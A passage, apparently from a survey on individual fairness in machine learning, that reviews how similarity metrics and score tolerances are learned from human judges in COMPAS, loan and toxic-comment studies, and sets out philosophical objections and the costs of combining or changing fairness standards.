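Long chains of constraints can leave a classifier with little freedom. The students' 1,432 constraints were too few to form long chains among the 5,829 defendants. Three times as many constraints, placed on random pairs, would connect more than half of the defendants to one another, and if the constraints allowed no tolerance, those defendants would all need the same score. People judging similarity with a clear idea of what it means would produce separate clusters instead.

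Shah also trained classifiers on the COMPAS data with each kind of rule, using tolerances of 0.039 and 0.063 taken from human judges. The Lipschitz version had a violation rate of 3.4% and an accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 16.1% and 67.8% for the threshold version. The two procedures also sampled pairs differently, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

Another of Shah's results shows a problem with any fixed tolerance. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way toward 0.5 eliminated the observed violations without changing any yes-or-no predictions. Only the probabilities got worse, with their Brier score, a measure of squared error, rising from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. A tolerance for scores protects people only if a bank uses the scores as probabilities. If it instead approves everyone above 0.5, two applicants with scores of 0.51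 and 0.49 pass the test but get opposite answers.

### Choosing the tolerance and the pairs

The tolerance must not depend on the model being tested. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes audits that set it from distances inside each model. A model that spreads people further apart internally then gets a larger tolerance and looks fairer, even if its predictions are no more consistent. For example, a gap of 0.20 between two predictions fails with a tolerance of 0.15 but passes with 0.25. Ding and colleagues instead choose one tolerance in advance for each data set and apply it to every model. Their audit compares random pairs without checking that the two cases are similar, so it is a better example of how to set a tolerance than of how to choose pairs.

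Zhao and Ng compare each person's score with a weighted average of similar people's scores instead of testing each pair. If the scores in every similar pair differ by no more than the tolerance, everyone's score is also within the tolerance of this average, but the converse is false. For example, if B has a score of 0.60 and two equally similar neighbours have 0.90 and 0.30, B's score matches their average exactly but differs from each neighbour's by 0.30. Someone with no similar neighbours also gets a perfect result, so Zhao and Ng report separately how many people have neighbours to be compared with. Their measure is useful for finding individuals whose scores look out of place, but it is weaker than either rule for pairs.

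When judges have covered only some pairs, a model can guess which others are similar. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for data arranged as a network, such as users of a social media site. The method trains a classifier with a penalty for treating the two members of a known similar pair differently, uses the classifier's internal representations to predict more similar pairs, and repeats. It treats unjudged pairs as unknown rather than dissimilar. It also adds some random pairs, because otherwise the predictions stay close to the people already judged. In tests on six networks, the method improved individual fairness while keeping accuracy high.

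A wrong guess can do more harm under a penalty than under strict constraints. If the bank must satisfy every constraint exactly, a false one reduces accuracy but leaves the true ones in force. A penalty lets the method trade one constraint against another, so if it wrongly links A to someone with a much higher score, it may raise A's score and open a gap with B.

### What a bank gives up

With pair constraints, a bank can use judges whose answers conflict, and it doesn't have to ask anyone to put a number on similarity. But a new applicant, J, gets no specific protection, because J's chances must be close to those of similar people only on average, or only if a judge reviews J's round and objects. A learned metric limits how far J's chances can differ from every other applicant's, although that limit may be wrong.

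Complaints are also hard to reuse. An objection to a gap of 0.30 between A and B does not show whether 0.20 would be acceptable, and if the bank replaces its model, the judge may have to start again. Answers to Jung and colleagues' question stay useful for longer because they are about the people rather than a particular set of scores.

Learning from complaints also harms the applicants in the early violations, because the judge objects only after the bank has acted. A bank could reduce this harm by showing the judge proposed scores before making any decisions. The judge would still have a lot of work, since reporting no violation among ten applicants requires considering all 45 pairs.

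A bank can also combine the two approaches. If it has a learned metric and a stakeholder says that A and B deserve the same treatment, it can lower their learned distance to the tolerance whenever the distance is larger. The distance limits how differently A and B can be treated, and lowering that limit never weakens anyone's protection. Each such judgment can therefore correct an overestimate without the bank relearning the metric.

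## What studies with human judges have found

Few researchers have collected the human judgments that all these methods depend on. Most of those who did asked about criminal defendants rather than loan or job applicants. Their questions also differed quite a bit from one another, and the answers depend a good deal on the question.

### Similarity derived from ratings

Wang and colleagues asked people about one defendant at a time. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant read the same 200 files from the Broward County data. For each file, they rated on a five-point scale how likely the defendant was to commit another crime within two years, said whether they would grant bail, and rated their confidence in the bail decision. The task took 71 minutes on average, or about 21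 seconds a file.

The researchers then treated defendants with similar risk ratings as similar people and fitted a Mahalanobis distance in three ways. The first method pulls defendants with the same rating together and pushes those with other ratings out of their neighbourhood. The second keeps all equally rated pairs close while spreading the remaining pairs apart. The third uses triplets, such as defendants rated 2, 3 and 5, where the one rated 2 counts as closer to the one rated 3 than to the one rated 5. They trained each method on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and repeated this for ten random splits.

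On the held-out defendants, the learned distances got significantly fewer triplets wrong than straight-line distance did, but were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues tabulated error rates only for a separate test on the COMPAS tool's own ten-point scores. In that test, the best learned distance got 38% of triplets wrong, compared with 40% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. When Wang and colleagues kept only triplets with a very clear difference in scores, the first two error rates fell to 29% and 31%. The improvement ranged from 1 to 5 percentage points, with a reported uncertainty of about 3 to 6 points, though they call it a large margin.

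The studies did not vary the number of ratings, so we don't know how many the methods need. Collecting the 4,000 ratings took little effort because each one places a defendant relative to all the others.

The bigger problem is that the learned distance probably reflects a difference in predicted risk rather than a judgment about who deserves similar treatment. The ratings place defendants on a single scale from low to high risk, so a teenager with one recent arrest and a 50-year-old with a long but old record count as identical if both get a 3. Participants also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost money for each that did not, which rewarded them for predicting crime.

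Participants also interpreted the ratings differently. On average, they granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 77% of them and others to none.

### Asking about pairs

Shah showed annotators two defendants from the same data and asked more directly, "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" The instructions defined two people as similarly situated if giving them significantly different risk scores would be unfair. The profiles showed age, sex, criminal history and the current charge but not race, although the task's heading named the population that the defendants came from. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, which makes 10,000 answers if every annotator saw every pair.

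Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 0 if annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.549 for the African-American defendants and 0.512 for the Caucasian ones. If annotators chose each answer half the time, two of them would have agreed on about 77% and 76% of pairs, respectively. This is considerably higher than the 58% to 68% that Tamuz and colleagues found for triplets of letters, tiles and neckties, where chance is also 50%. Random pairs of defendants may include more easy cases.

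Shah fitted a separate Mahalanobis distance to the majority votes for each population, assuming that the probability of a "similar" vote is

1 / (1 + exp(−5(1 − distance))).

Two defendants at distance 1 therefore have an even chance of being called similar. Shah does not report testing how well the fitted distances predict votes on new pairs, so the agreement figures describe the annotators, not the metric.

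Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 online participants 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. In every pair, a model had classed one defendant as low-risk and the other as high-risk. In the published example, both defendants face a violent non-felony charge and have 15 earlier arrests, but the low-risk defendant has one conviction and the high-risk defendant has two. Participants said whether the high-risk label was fair compared with the other defendant's label.

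They called it fair 56% of the time. The share barely changed when the researchers added one more fact about each defendant:

| Also shown | Answers | "Fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 854 | 54.0% |
| Race | 798 | 55.9% |
| Sex | 784 | 54.2% |
| Age | 840 | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the ratings don't support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that a similarity function should consider age and sex but ignore race. Their case for age rests on legal arguments and on participants' written explanations. Of the 66 explanations that mentioned age, 62% used it to justify a "fair" answer. Only 13 explanations mentioned race, and most of those said it should make no difference.

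Taken literally, these answers put the two defendants at the maximum distance from each other, because opposite yes-or-no labels are a treatment distance of 1 and the Lipschitz condition requires the distance between the defendants to be at least as large. It seems unlikely that people think one extra conviction makes two defendants as different as possible. They may accept that every cut-off separates some similar people, or they may have checked only that the worse record got the worse label. Jung and colleagues instead asked students about equal treatment without showing them any decision, and the students wanted it for two-thirds of random pairs. The participants and defendants were different, so the wording may not explain the whole contrast, but a designer can't assume that "treat them equally" and "this difference is unfair" will produce the same metric.

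### What judges look at

A metric can only reproduce people's judgments if it uses the information they use. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people care if someone's record is improving or worsening. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 149 participants. Some saw four years of arrests for pairs of defendants, and the others saw four years of income for pairs of households. Participants rated how different the members of each pair were in trend, in total, and overall. They also gave each defendant or household the risk score they considered fair.

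| | Correlation with trend | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference, arrests | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Overall difference, income | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gap in fair scores, arrests | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gap in fair scores, income | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trend mattered more than the total in every case. The design probably exaggerates this a little, because participants rated the overall difference right after rating trend and total, and a chart of four numbers has little else to consider. But the scores show the same pattern.

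This is a problem for a distance fitted to COMPAS-style files, which record only the total number of earlier offences. A defendant with 1, 2, 3 and 4 offences in successive years has the same total as an otherwise identical defendant with 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. If the file lists each year separately, a Mahalanobis distance can represent the trend as a weighted combination of the years.

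These participants gave both a distance and a pair of fair scores, so their answers could be used to check whether people's own scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition. None of the study's research questions covered this.

### Predicting judgments about text

The most thorough attempt to learn similarity from people is *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022), which studies online comments. The researchers wanted a program that detects toxic comments and treats two comments alike if they differ only in the group they mention. Swapping words doesn't always produce such a pair. For example, replacing "old" with "gay" in a description of a film introduces an insult. They therefore generated 100,000 pairs by replacing words, using a model that rewrites text in a different style, and asking the language model GPT-3. They then asked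 crowd workers which pairs deserved equal treatment.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep another. They could also answer that deleting one and keeping the other would be justified, but not the reverse. Pilot experiments had attracted many bots and people who misunderstood the task, so the researchers required workers to first get nine out of ten obvious cases right. This improves the data, but it also selects workers who share the researchers' view of what is obvious.

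Nine workers judged each of an initial 720 pairs. They called unequal treatment unfair in 83% to 86% of their answers, depending on how the researchers had generated the pair. Taking the majority vote for each pair raised these figures to 94% to 98%. Five workers judged each of 500 random pairs that the researchers kept for testing. Equal treatment was favoured in 71% of individual answers and 79% of majority votes.

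Dorner and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the answers. In each of six rounds, they used it to select the 1,000 pairs with the least certain predictions, and one worker labelled each pair. This produced 5,490 usable labels at about eight cents each before fees. Two more workers checked 500 of the "equal treatment" labels that looked most doubtful, and the majority vote overturned 47% of them.

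The classifier labelled 81.1% of the test pairs correctly. Always answering "treat them alike" would have been correct for 78.8%, so thousands of judgments improved accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. The classifier recognised 95.5% of the pairs that people wanted treated alike, but only 28.6% of those that people were willing to treat differently.

These errors are the safer kind, because wrongly calling a pair alike is like underestimating a distance and does not remove protection. The classifier made the opposite mistake, which does remove protection, for 4.5% of the pairs that deserved equal treatment. With a lower threshold for calling comments different, it recognised 46.6% of the pairs that could be treated differently, but left 13.2% of the pairs that deserved equal treatment unprotected.

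Finally, the researchers trained programs to detect toxic comments, with a penalty for treating supposedly similar comments differently. They tested these programs on the pairs that a majority of workers wanted treated alike.

| Pairs used in the penalty | Balanced accuracy | Test pairs treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Word replacement, longer list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
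| All 100,000 generated pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Only pairs the learned classifier kept | 85.9% | 97.4% |

Most of the gain came from generating pairs, which needed no fairness judgments. Using the judgments to filter the pairs added 0.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Dorner and colleagues suggest that filtering made little difference because most of the generated pairs were good. When they deliberately added 10,000 bad pairs, balanced accuracy fell to 71.1%, and filtering raised it to 79.3%, although the results without filtering varied widely between runs. Human judgments are likely to be more useful when a designer has no good way to guess in advance which people are similar.

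### How large a gap people accept

Shah separately collected judgments about how far apart two scores may be, which similarity votes do not measure. The respondents were 30 Black or African-American people and 30 White or Caucasian people. Each saw 200 pairs of defendants within the border of similarity, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the difference between the scores was acceptable, for a total of 12,000 answers.

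For each respondent, Shah fitted a curve to the answers and found the gap at which the chance of acceptance falls to 50%. A stricter summary is the largest gap below which the respondent accepted at least 90% of the differences.

| | Black or African-American respondents | White or Caucasian respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Differences accepted | 42% | 50% |
| Median gap, 50% rule | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median gap, 90% rule | 0.035 | 0.060 |
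| Middle half of respondents, 90% rule | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |
| Fleiss' κ | 0.40 | 0.43 |

These tolerances are so small that, if they applied to loans, neither panel's median would allow the original gap of 0.08 between A and B. They also vary far more within each panel than between the panels. The bootstrap interval for the difference between the medians under the 90% rule runs from −0.035 to 0.075, so the panels may not differ at all. Even a clear difference could have come from either the respondents or the cases, because each panel judged defendants of its own group, selected with a different fitted distance.

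Multiplying the fitted distance by the tolerance gives a fairness metric for the Lipschitz condition. With a tolerance of 0.039, outcomes for two defendants on the border of similarity may differ by up to 0.039, and outcomes for a pair half as far apart may differ by up to about 0.020. Shah points out that this proportional rule is an extra assumption, since respondents judged only absolute gaps. The answers could be used to test this assumption by checking whether people accept smaller gaps for pairs that are closer together, but Shah reports only one tolerance per respondent for each rule.

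Using the median also means that half of the respondents would set a stricter limit. Under the 50% rule, even the median respondent has only a 50% chance of accepting a gap equal to the median. A designer who wanted to avoid overestimating the acceptable gap would choose a lower number.

### Training with the judges' tolerances

Shah then used these tolerances to train neural networks that predict reoffending. A penalty discouraged score gaps above the limit, and a violation was a pair within the border of similarity whose gap exceeded 0.039 or 0.063, depending on the population. For comparison, Shah also took the network trained with loose tolerances and compressed its scores, by replacing each score h with

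0.5 + α(h − 0.5).

| Method | Violations | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz penalty, tolerances 0.10 and 0.10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Lipschitz penalty, tolerances 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| Lipschitz penalty, tolerances 0.039 and 0.039 | 1.9% | 66.6% | 0.222 |
| Threshold penalty, tolerances 0.10 and 0.10 | 31.2% | 67.9% | 0.210 |
| Threshold penalty, tolerances 0.039 and 0.063 | 16.1% | 67.8% | 0.212 |
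| Compression, α = 0.75 | 9.5% | 68.1% | 0.216 |
| Compression, α = 0.50 | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| Compression, α = 0.10 | 0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

With the Lipschitz penalty, switching from loose tolerances to the respondents' medians removed about 85% of the violations and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Compressing the scores by halving each one's distance from 0.5 left even fewer violations without lowering accuracy.

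Compression does not use the judges' similarity judgments, and it changes no decisions made at a cut-off of 0.5. A low violation rate combined with high accuracy is therefore not evidence that a system has become fairer to anyone.

Compression raises the Brier score. For example, if 70% of people like A repay their loans, moving A's score from 0.70 to 0.52 raises its expected squared error from 0.210 to 0.242. Training does better on this measure. Interpolating between the rows for compression suggests that compressing scores enough to reduce violations to 3.4% would give a Brier score of about 0.223, compared with 0.218 for the trained network. Shah's comparison does not show whether this advantage comes from the judges' metric, because it doesn't include a network trained with an arbitrary metric.

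The metric used in training also differs from the one fitted to the annotators' votes. Shah fitted the distances to seven features: age, number of earlier offences, three counts of juvenile offences, the degree of the charge, and sex. The training data replaced the last two with the COMPAS tool's scores for general and violent reoffending, but the matrices stayed the same. The weights that annotators had implicitly given to sex and the seriousness of the charge therefore became weights on two risk scores they never saw. Two defendants whom the annotators would call similar may be far apart under the new distance, and two they would call different may be close. Shah acknowledges that the matrices reflect human judgment only for the original features. The violation rates in the table therefore measure compliance with a fixed formula rather than with anyone's judgment.

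### Language models as substitute judges

If language models could stand in for human judges, a designer could ask millions of questions. The evidence so far comes from the related problem of judging whether ways of dividing resources are fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared each language model's judgments on this problem with those of individual human participants. The rate of matching answers ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4. Both models date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

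No model could match everyone's judgments, because people disagree. If 70% of people call a division fair, a model that always gives the majority answer will match only 70% of them. The models did best where people largely agreed, such as when someone received a very small or very large share. This makes them less useful for building a fairness metric, because designers least need more answers in these easy cases. Nobody in these experiments judged similarity between people, so a bank that wanted to use a model as its arbiter would first have to compare it with human judges on its own applicants.

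### The answers collected and the answers required

The studies collected thousands of answers, mostly in the form of yes-or-no judgments about pairs.

| Study | Judges | Answers | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 4,000 | The risk that one person reoffends |
| Jung and colleagues | 43 | 2,150 | Whether two people deserve equal treatment |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 234 | 3,276 | Whether opposite labels are fair |
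| Dorner and colleagues | Crowd workers | About 15,500 | Whether two comments deserve equal treatment |
| Shah, similarity | 10 per population | About 10,000 | Whether two people are similarly situated |
| Shah, tolerance | 60 | 12,000 | Whether a score gap is acceptable |

None of these judges answered a triplet query, although much of the theory is built on triplets. In number alone, the larger studies collected enough judgments to sort 1,000 people by their similarity to one of Ilvento's representatives, which takes about 10,000 comparisons. Sorting them for 156 representatives would take about a hundred times as many judgments as those studies collected. Jung and colleagues' theorem about new people requires 175 million judged pairs to keep the average violation within 0.10, about 80,000 times as many as the students in their study judged.

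The theorems are so conservative that a study can miss their requirements and still have useful data. Shah's matrices have 28 distinct entries each, and 500 pairs with ten votes apiece may well be enough to estimate them. But when a study is too small for the theorems' guarantees to apply, its metric has to be tested on how well it predicts new judgments. In the table, only Wang and colleagues fitted a distance between people and tested it that way.

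No study in the table tested the Lipschitz guarantee from end to end with human answers. Such a test would fit a distance to some judges' answers, train a classifier to obey it, and then ask judges about the classifier's treatment of people the judges had not seen before. Olson and colleagues completed the first two steps and checked the result against a known metric, but used computer-generated answers instead of human ones. Shah asked people to judge both similarity and tolerance, but changed the features between the two tasks and counted violations with the fitted distance.

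Dorner and colleagues came closest to testing the Lipschitz condition on human judgments. They point out that for yes-or-no decisions the condition reduces to a list of pairs that must get the same decision, so checking human-judged pairs tests the condition for that kind of classifier. Their classifier gave the same decision to both comments in all but about 10 of the 394 pairs that people judged should be treated alike. This is a good average, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment for every pair. The test also compared comments with versions rewritten to mention another group, rather than comparing two different people.

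The missing experiment would not be expensive. It could reuse Shah's tolerance question, in which people judge whether a score gap between two defendants is acceptable. Asking new respondents this question about new defendants, using the trained network's scores, would show how often the network produces gaps that people find unacceptable.

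## Disagreement, bias and changing standards

The guarantees described so far limit how much a bank's treatment of two applicants can depart from the arbiter's view of them. They protect the applicants only if that view is fair, so the theory assumes an arbiter who is fair-minded, well informed and consistent. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises four philosophical objections, some to the principle of similar treatment and some to learning a metric from people.

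### Similar treatment can still be unfair

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is at most a necessary condition for fairness, and gives two examples of unfair decisions that meet it. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants alike, but those who would have done well can rightly complain. The makers of a risk tool could also treat similar defendants alike while raising every defendant's score by the same amount for no reason.

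Better judges or a better metric would not stop the bank from lowering everyone's score by the same amount. If it lowers the scores of A, B and C from 0.70, 0.62 and 0.40 to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.10, every gap between them stays the same and every limit still holds.

One could reply that these decisions are unjust or harmful but not unfair. In a revised version of the paper, Fleisher answers that on one influential view justice is fairness, and that a rejected applicant would call the decision unfair. Even if the reply worked, individual fairness would still permit decisions that are clearly wrong.

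*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows that a vendor can also target the harm at a group. The vendor picks a range of scores in which the group is concentrated, reverses the order of the scores within it, and lowers everyone above the range by twice its width. This "folding" never widens the gap between two people, so it cannot break a Lipschitz limit. Folding the range from 0.60 to 0.70 moves A from 0.70 to 0.50 and B from 0.62 to 0.58, so A now ranks below B. C stays at 0.40. An applicant at 0.90 drops to 0.70 but stays well ahead of all three.

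The vendor can therefore favour the group's weaker members and later cite their failures against the whole group. Dwork and colleagues had used the same abuse as an argument against statistical parity. Folding also affects other people in or above the range, so it suits only a vendor who accepts that effect. Räz suggests requiring scores to preserve the correct order where the task has one. The one-sided answer options that Jung and colleagues gave their stakeholders could be used to establish such an order.

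### Bias that more judges do not remove

Fleisher's second objection is that a learned metric reproduces the arbiters' judgments, including any biases. Decades of psychological research suggest that people have biases they are unaware of. Averaging the judgments of many arbiters removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that the arbiters share.

Suppose the right distance between A and B is 0.10, but a common prejudice about B's neighbourhood adds 0.15 to every judge's answer. Each answer also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of four judges' answers will be about 0.25, give or take 0.05. With 100 judges, the margin shrinks to 0.01, but the average stays at about 0.25. Hiring more judges therefore only makes the bank more confident in a distance that allows it to score B 25 percentage points below A.

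Agreement between judges, such as Shah measured, is not evidence that they are unbiased, because a shared bias also makes people agree. Some researchers think the evidence for unconscious bias reflects prejudices that people hide. Fleisher points out that a hidden prejudice would distort the metric just as much.

Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento had proposed a check for it. The designer asks an arbiter whether a sensitive detail, such as race, should affect a particular judgment. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same people with that detail removed or changed. If their answers differ from the first arbiter's, the designer looks into why.

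The check needs many answers, because two arbiters may disagree for reasons unrelated to the detail. If removing it raised the share of arbiters who call two applicants alike from 50% to 60%, a designer would need about 390 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar comparison by showing only some participants the defendants' race, and found no significant change with about 800 answers per version. The check also misses bias that works through details left in the file, such as an address. Ilvento doubts that anyone can remove every trace of race or gender, and notes that arbiters sometimes need this information to judge fairly.

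Fleisher's remedy is to use individual fairness together with group statistics. If the human judges share a bias that adds 0.15 to the distance between every member of a group and similar outsiders, a bank could lower the whole group's chances by 15 percentage points without breaking the limit set by the learned metric. The group's approval rate would reveal the drop. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of standard do not fundamentally conflict.

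### Records that misdescribe people

Even an unbiased judge can be misled by the recorded information about a person. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, which contains the traits a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which contains the recorded features. A college may care about grit, for example, but see only a survey score. The paper defines fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space.

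Friedler and colleagues show that a classifier can guarantee similar treatment for people who are truly similar if the records are accurate, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get". For example, suppose the recorded distances between people differ from the true ones by at most 0.05, and the distances between their treatments differ from the recorded ones by at most 0.03. The treatment distances will then be within 0.08 of the true distances.

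The guarantee fails if the records distort differences between groups more than differences within them. Friedler and colleagues call this uneven distortion structural bias. They cite research suggesting that some verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. Two equally able students may therefore have very different scores, and a classifier that uses only the scores has no information showing that the students are alike.

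*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's records will overstate how often its members reoffend. Most studies with human judges have used criminal records, so this problem may affect them too, and judges who read the same distorted records will tend to make the same mistake.

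An arbiter who knows about the distortion can correct for it only if the file shows each person's group. Ilvento's check for bias removes this information. A designer who wants both the correction and a check for bias could show group membership and ask arbiters to explain any judgment that depends on it.

Structural bias also complicates the use of group statistics. Friedler and colleagues show that equalising outcomes between groups prevents discrimination if the groups are alike in the construct space, an assumption they call "we're all equal". If instead the records are accurate and the groups differ, equalising outcomes treats individuals unfairly. The construct space cannot be observed, so nobody can tell from the data which assumption is right.

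A bank can still use a gap in approval rates as a reason to re-examine its metric without committing to close the gap. This fits Fleisher's later paper, *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, which argues that meeting a fairness criterion can be evidence that a system is fair but does not define fairness. The strength of this evidence depends on what people know about the system and its setting.

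### Moral judgments inside the metric

Fleisher's third objection is that building a fairness metric requires first deciding what is fair. Measuring similarity for a task means choosing which features count, and that is partly a moral choice.

Fleisher compares two universities whose admissions systems both take race into account. The first system learned from past decisions that favoured white applicants. It predicts success accurately, because racism at the university holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. It might count a black applicant who scored 1250 as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400. Each university could write down a metric that its own system satisfies, so the idea of similarity does not explain why the second system is more acceptable.

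*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that anyone who defines a distance for individual fairness already relies on some notion of fairness. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about the rule that like cases should be treated alike. Räz gives an extreme case in which the files are detailed enough to tell any two people apart and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1, so every classifier satisfies individual fairness.

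The best reply is to give up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. On this view, people supply the moral judgments, the metric combines them, and the Lipschitz condition applies them to cases nobody has considered. Fleisher calls this reply promising. It also describes what researchers who learn metrics are trying to do, since Ilvento's arbiter supplies the judgments.

The objection still matters when designers choose what to ask people. Wang and colleagues' participants rated risk, so a metric fitted to their ratings leaves the moral question to whoever chose risk as the relevant criterion.

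### Applicants whom nobody can rank

The fourth objection is that some values have no common scale. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot decide. Claire retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot decide, although it would clearly prefer Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300.

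Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that the distance between Bridget and each version of Claire is almost zero. If both distances are 0.01, the triangle inequality puts the two versions of Claire at most 0.02 apart. But the committee finds it easy to choose between those two versions, so the distance between them should be much larger than 0.01.

The argument is weaker than the other three because it equates being hard to rank with being similar. An arbiter could put Bridget 0.20 from both versions of Claire, and the two versions 0.02 apart, without breaking the triangle inequality. The Lipschitz condition doesn't require a ranking. However, a distance of 0.20 would let the college give Bridget and Claire quite different chances even though the committee had no reason to prefer either. If the committee wants Bridget's chances to be nearly equal to those of each version of Claire,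 the two versions must also have nearly equal chances, whatever metric the college uses.

Bechavod and colleagues drop the triangle inequality, which removes the contradiction in the distances. Fleisher replies that any single number would still misrepresent values that cannot be traded off against one another. A partial ranking might represent them better, but it would constrain treatment less.

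### Choosing and replacing arbiters

Ilvento leaves open who should judge, but asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters, and whether prospective arbiters should have to pass a test for bias. One reason not to settle these questions in advance is that the designer can replace arbiters later. If the designer learns a separate submetric from each arbiter and combines them, removing one arbiter leaves the others' work intact. The designer can also replace old judgments as attitudes change.

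However, arbiters with separate submetrics can no longer divide the comparisons among themselves. For 1,000 people and one representative, five arbiters would need about 50,000 comparisons in total instead of 10,000.

Ilvento calls disagreement "a feature, not a bug" and would worry about a system that never encountered any. Arbiters may disagree because they know different things, because society has no settled view, or because the system displayed a file badly. Discussion may resolve the first kind. Where society has no settled view, Ilvento suggests that a fair procedure may be better than a learned metric. Arguments about two particular applicants may be easier to settle than arguments about fairness in general.

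This is a good answer to ordinary disagreement, but it does not address Fleisher's worry about bias. When all the arbiters share a prejudice, there is no disagreement to investigate. A designer is more likely to find such a prejudice by recruiting arbiters from different backgrounds.

### Combining two judges

Some disagreements will survive discussion. For small ones, Ilvento suggests taking the smallest distance that any arbiter gives for each pair. Suppose two judges agree about A and C but disagree about B:

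| Pair | First judge | Second judge | Smaller distance | Limit through any chain | Larger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

A bank can satisfy both judges by using the smaller of their two distances for each pair. The scores of A and C must then each be within 0.10 of B's, so they can differ by at most 0.20, even though both judges would accept a difference of 0.35. Suppose the bank wants to approve A and refuse C, and loses 1 for each wrong outcome. Its minimum expected loss on A and C is then 0.80, compared with 0.65 under either judge alone.

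Using the larger distances gives the bank more freedom but may satisfy neither judge. Scores of 0.70 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.40 for C stay within those distances, yet the gap of 0.30 between A and B is three times what the first judge allows. Taking the maximum is safe when combining estimates from several representatives because they all estimate one arbiter's metric, but arbiters who disagree have no common metric to estimate.

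With more people, using the smaller distances can force everyone to have the same score. Suppose one judge sorts 1,000 applicants into 20 classes by income, another sorts them into 20 classes by repayment history, and each considers the members of a class identical. If every income class includes someone from every repayment class, any two applicants are linked through someone who shares an income class with one and a repayment class with the other. The bank must then give all 1,000 the same chance, although each judge distinguished 20 kinds of applicant.

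Another option is to let each community's judges set the limits for its own members. Shah studies standards of this kind and points out that, unless somebody also sets limits between communities, the bank could give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in another a score of one.

### What it costs to change a standard

If a bank replaces its judges or adds new ones, it may have to change scores that were fair under the old standard. Shah asks how much the scores must change, measured by the largest change in any one person's score.

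For a fixed group of people, the smallest possible cost is again half the largest excess. The excess for two people is the amount by which the difference between their scores exceeds the total limit along the shortest chain between them.

Suppose the bank has followed the first judge, with scores of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.40, and must also satisfy the second. The gap between B and C is 0.22, which exceeds the limit of 0.10 by 0.12, the largest excess. At least one score must therefore move by 0.06 or more.

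Shah also gives a rule that achieves this minimum. For each person u, the bank computes two numbers,

lowest value of (v's score + chain limit between u and v), and

highest value of (v's score − chain limit between u and v),

over everyone v in the group, including u. The person's new score is the average of the two. For A, B and C, the rule gives 0.65, 0.56 and 0.46, which satisfy both judges.

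### Four applicants and two possible standards

The cost can be much higher if the bank must keep the old standard, or act before it knows the new one. Shah illustrates this with four people, W, X, Y and Z, whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The old standard lets neighbours in this order differ by up to 1/3. One possible new standard limits the gaps between W and X and between Y and Z to 1/6. The other limits only the gap between X and Y to 1/6.

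| What the scores must satisfy | New scores for W, X, Y and Z | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| First new standard | 1/12, 1/4, 3/4, 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Second new standard | 0, 5/12, 7/12, 1 | 1/12 |
| First new standard and the old one | 1/6, 1/3, 2/3, 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Both new standards and the old one | 1/4, 5/12, 7/12, 3/4 | 1/4 |

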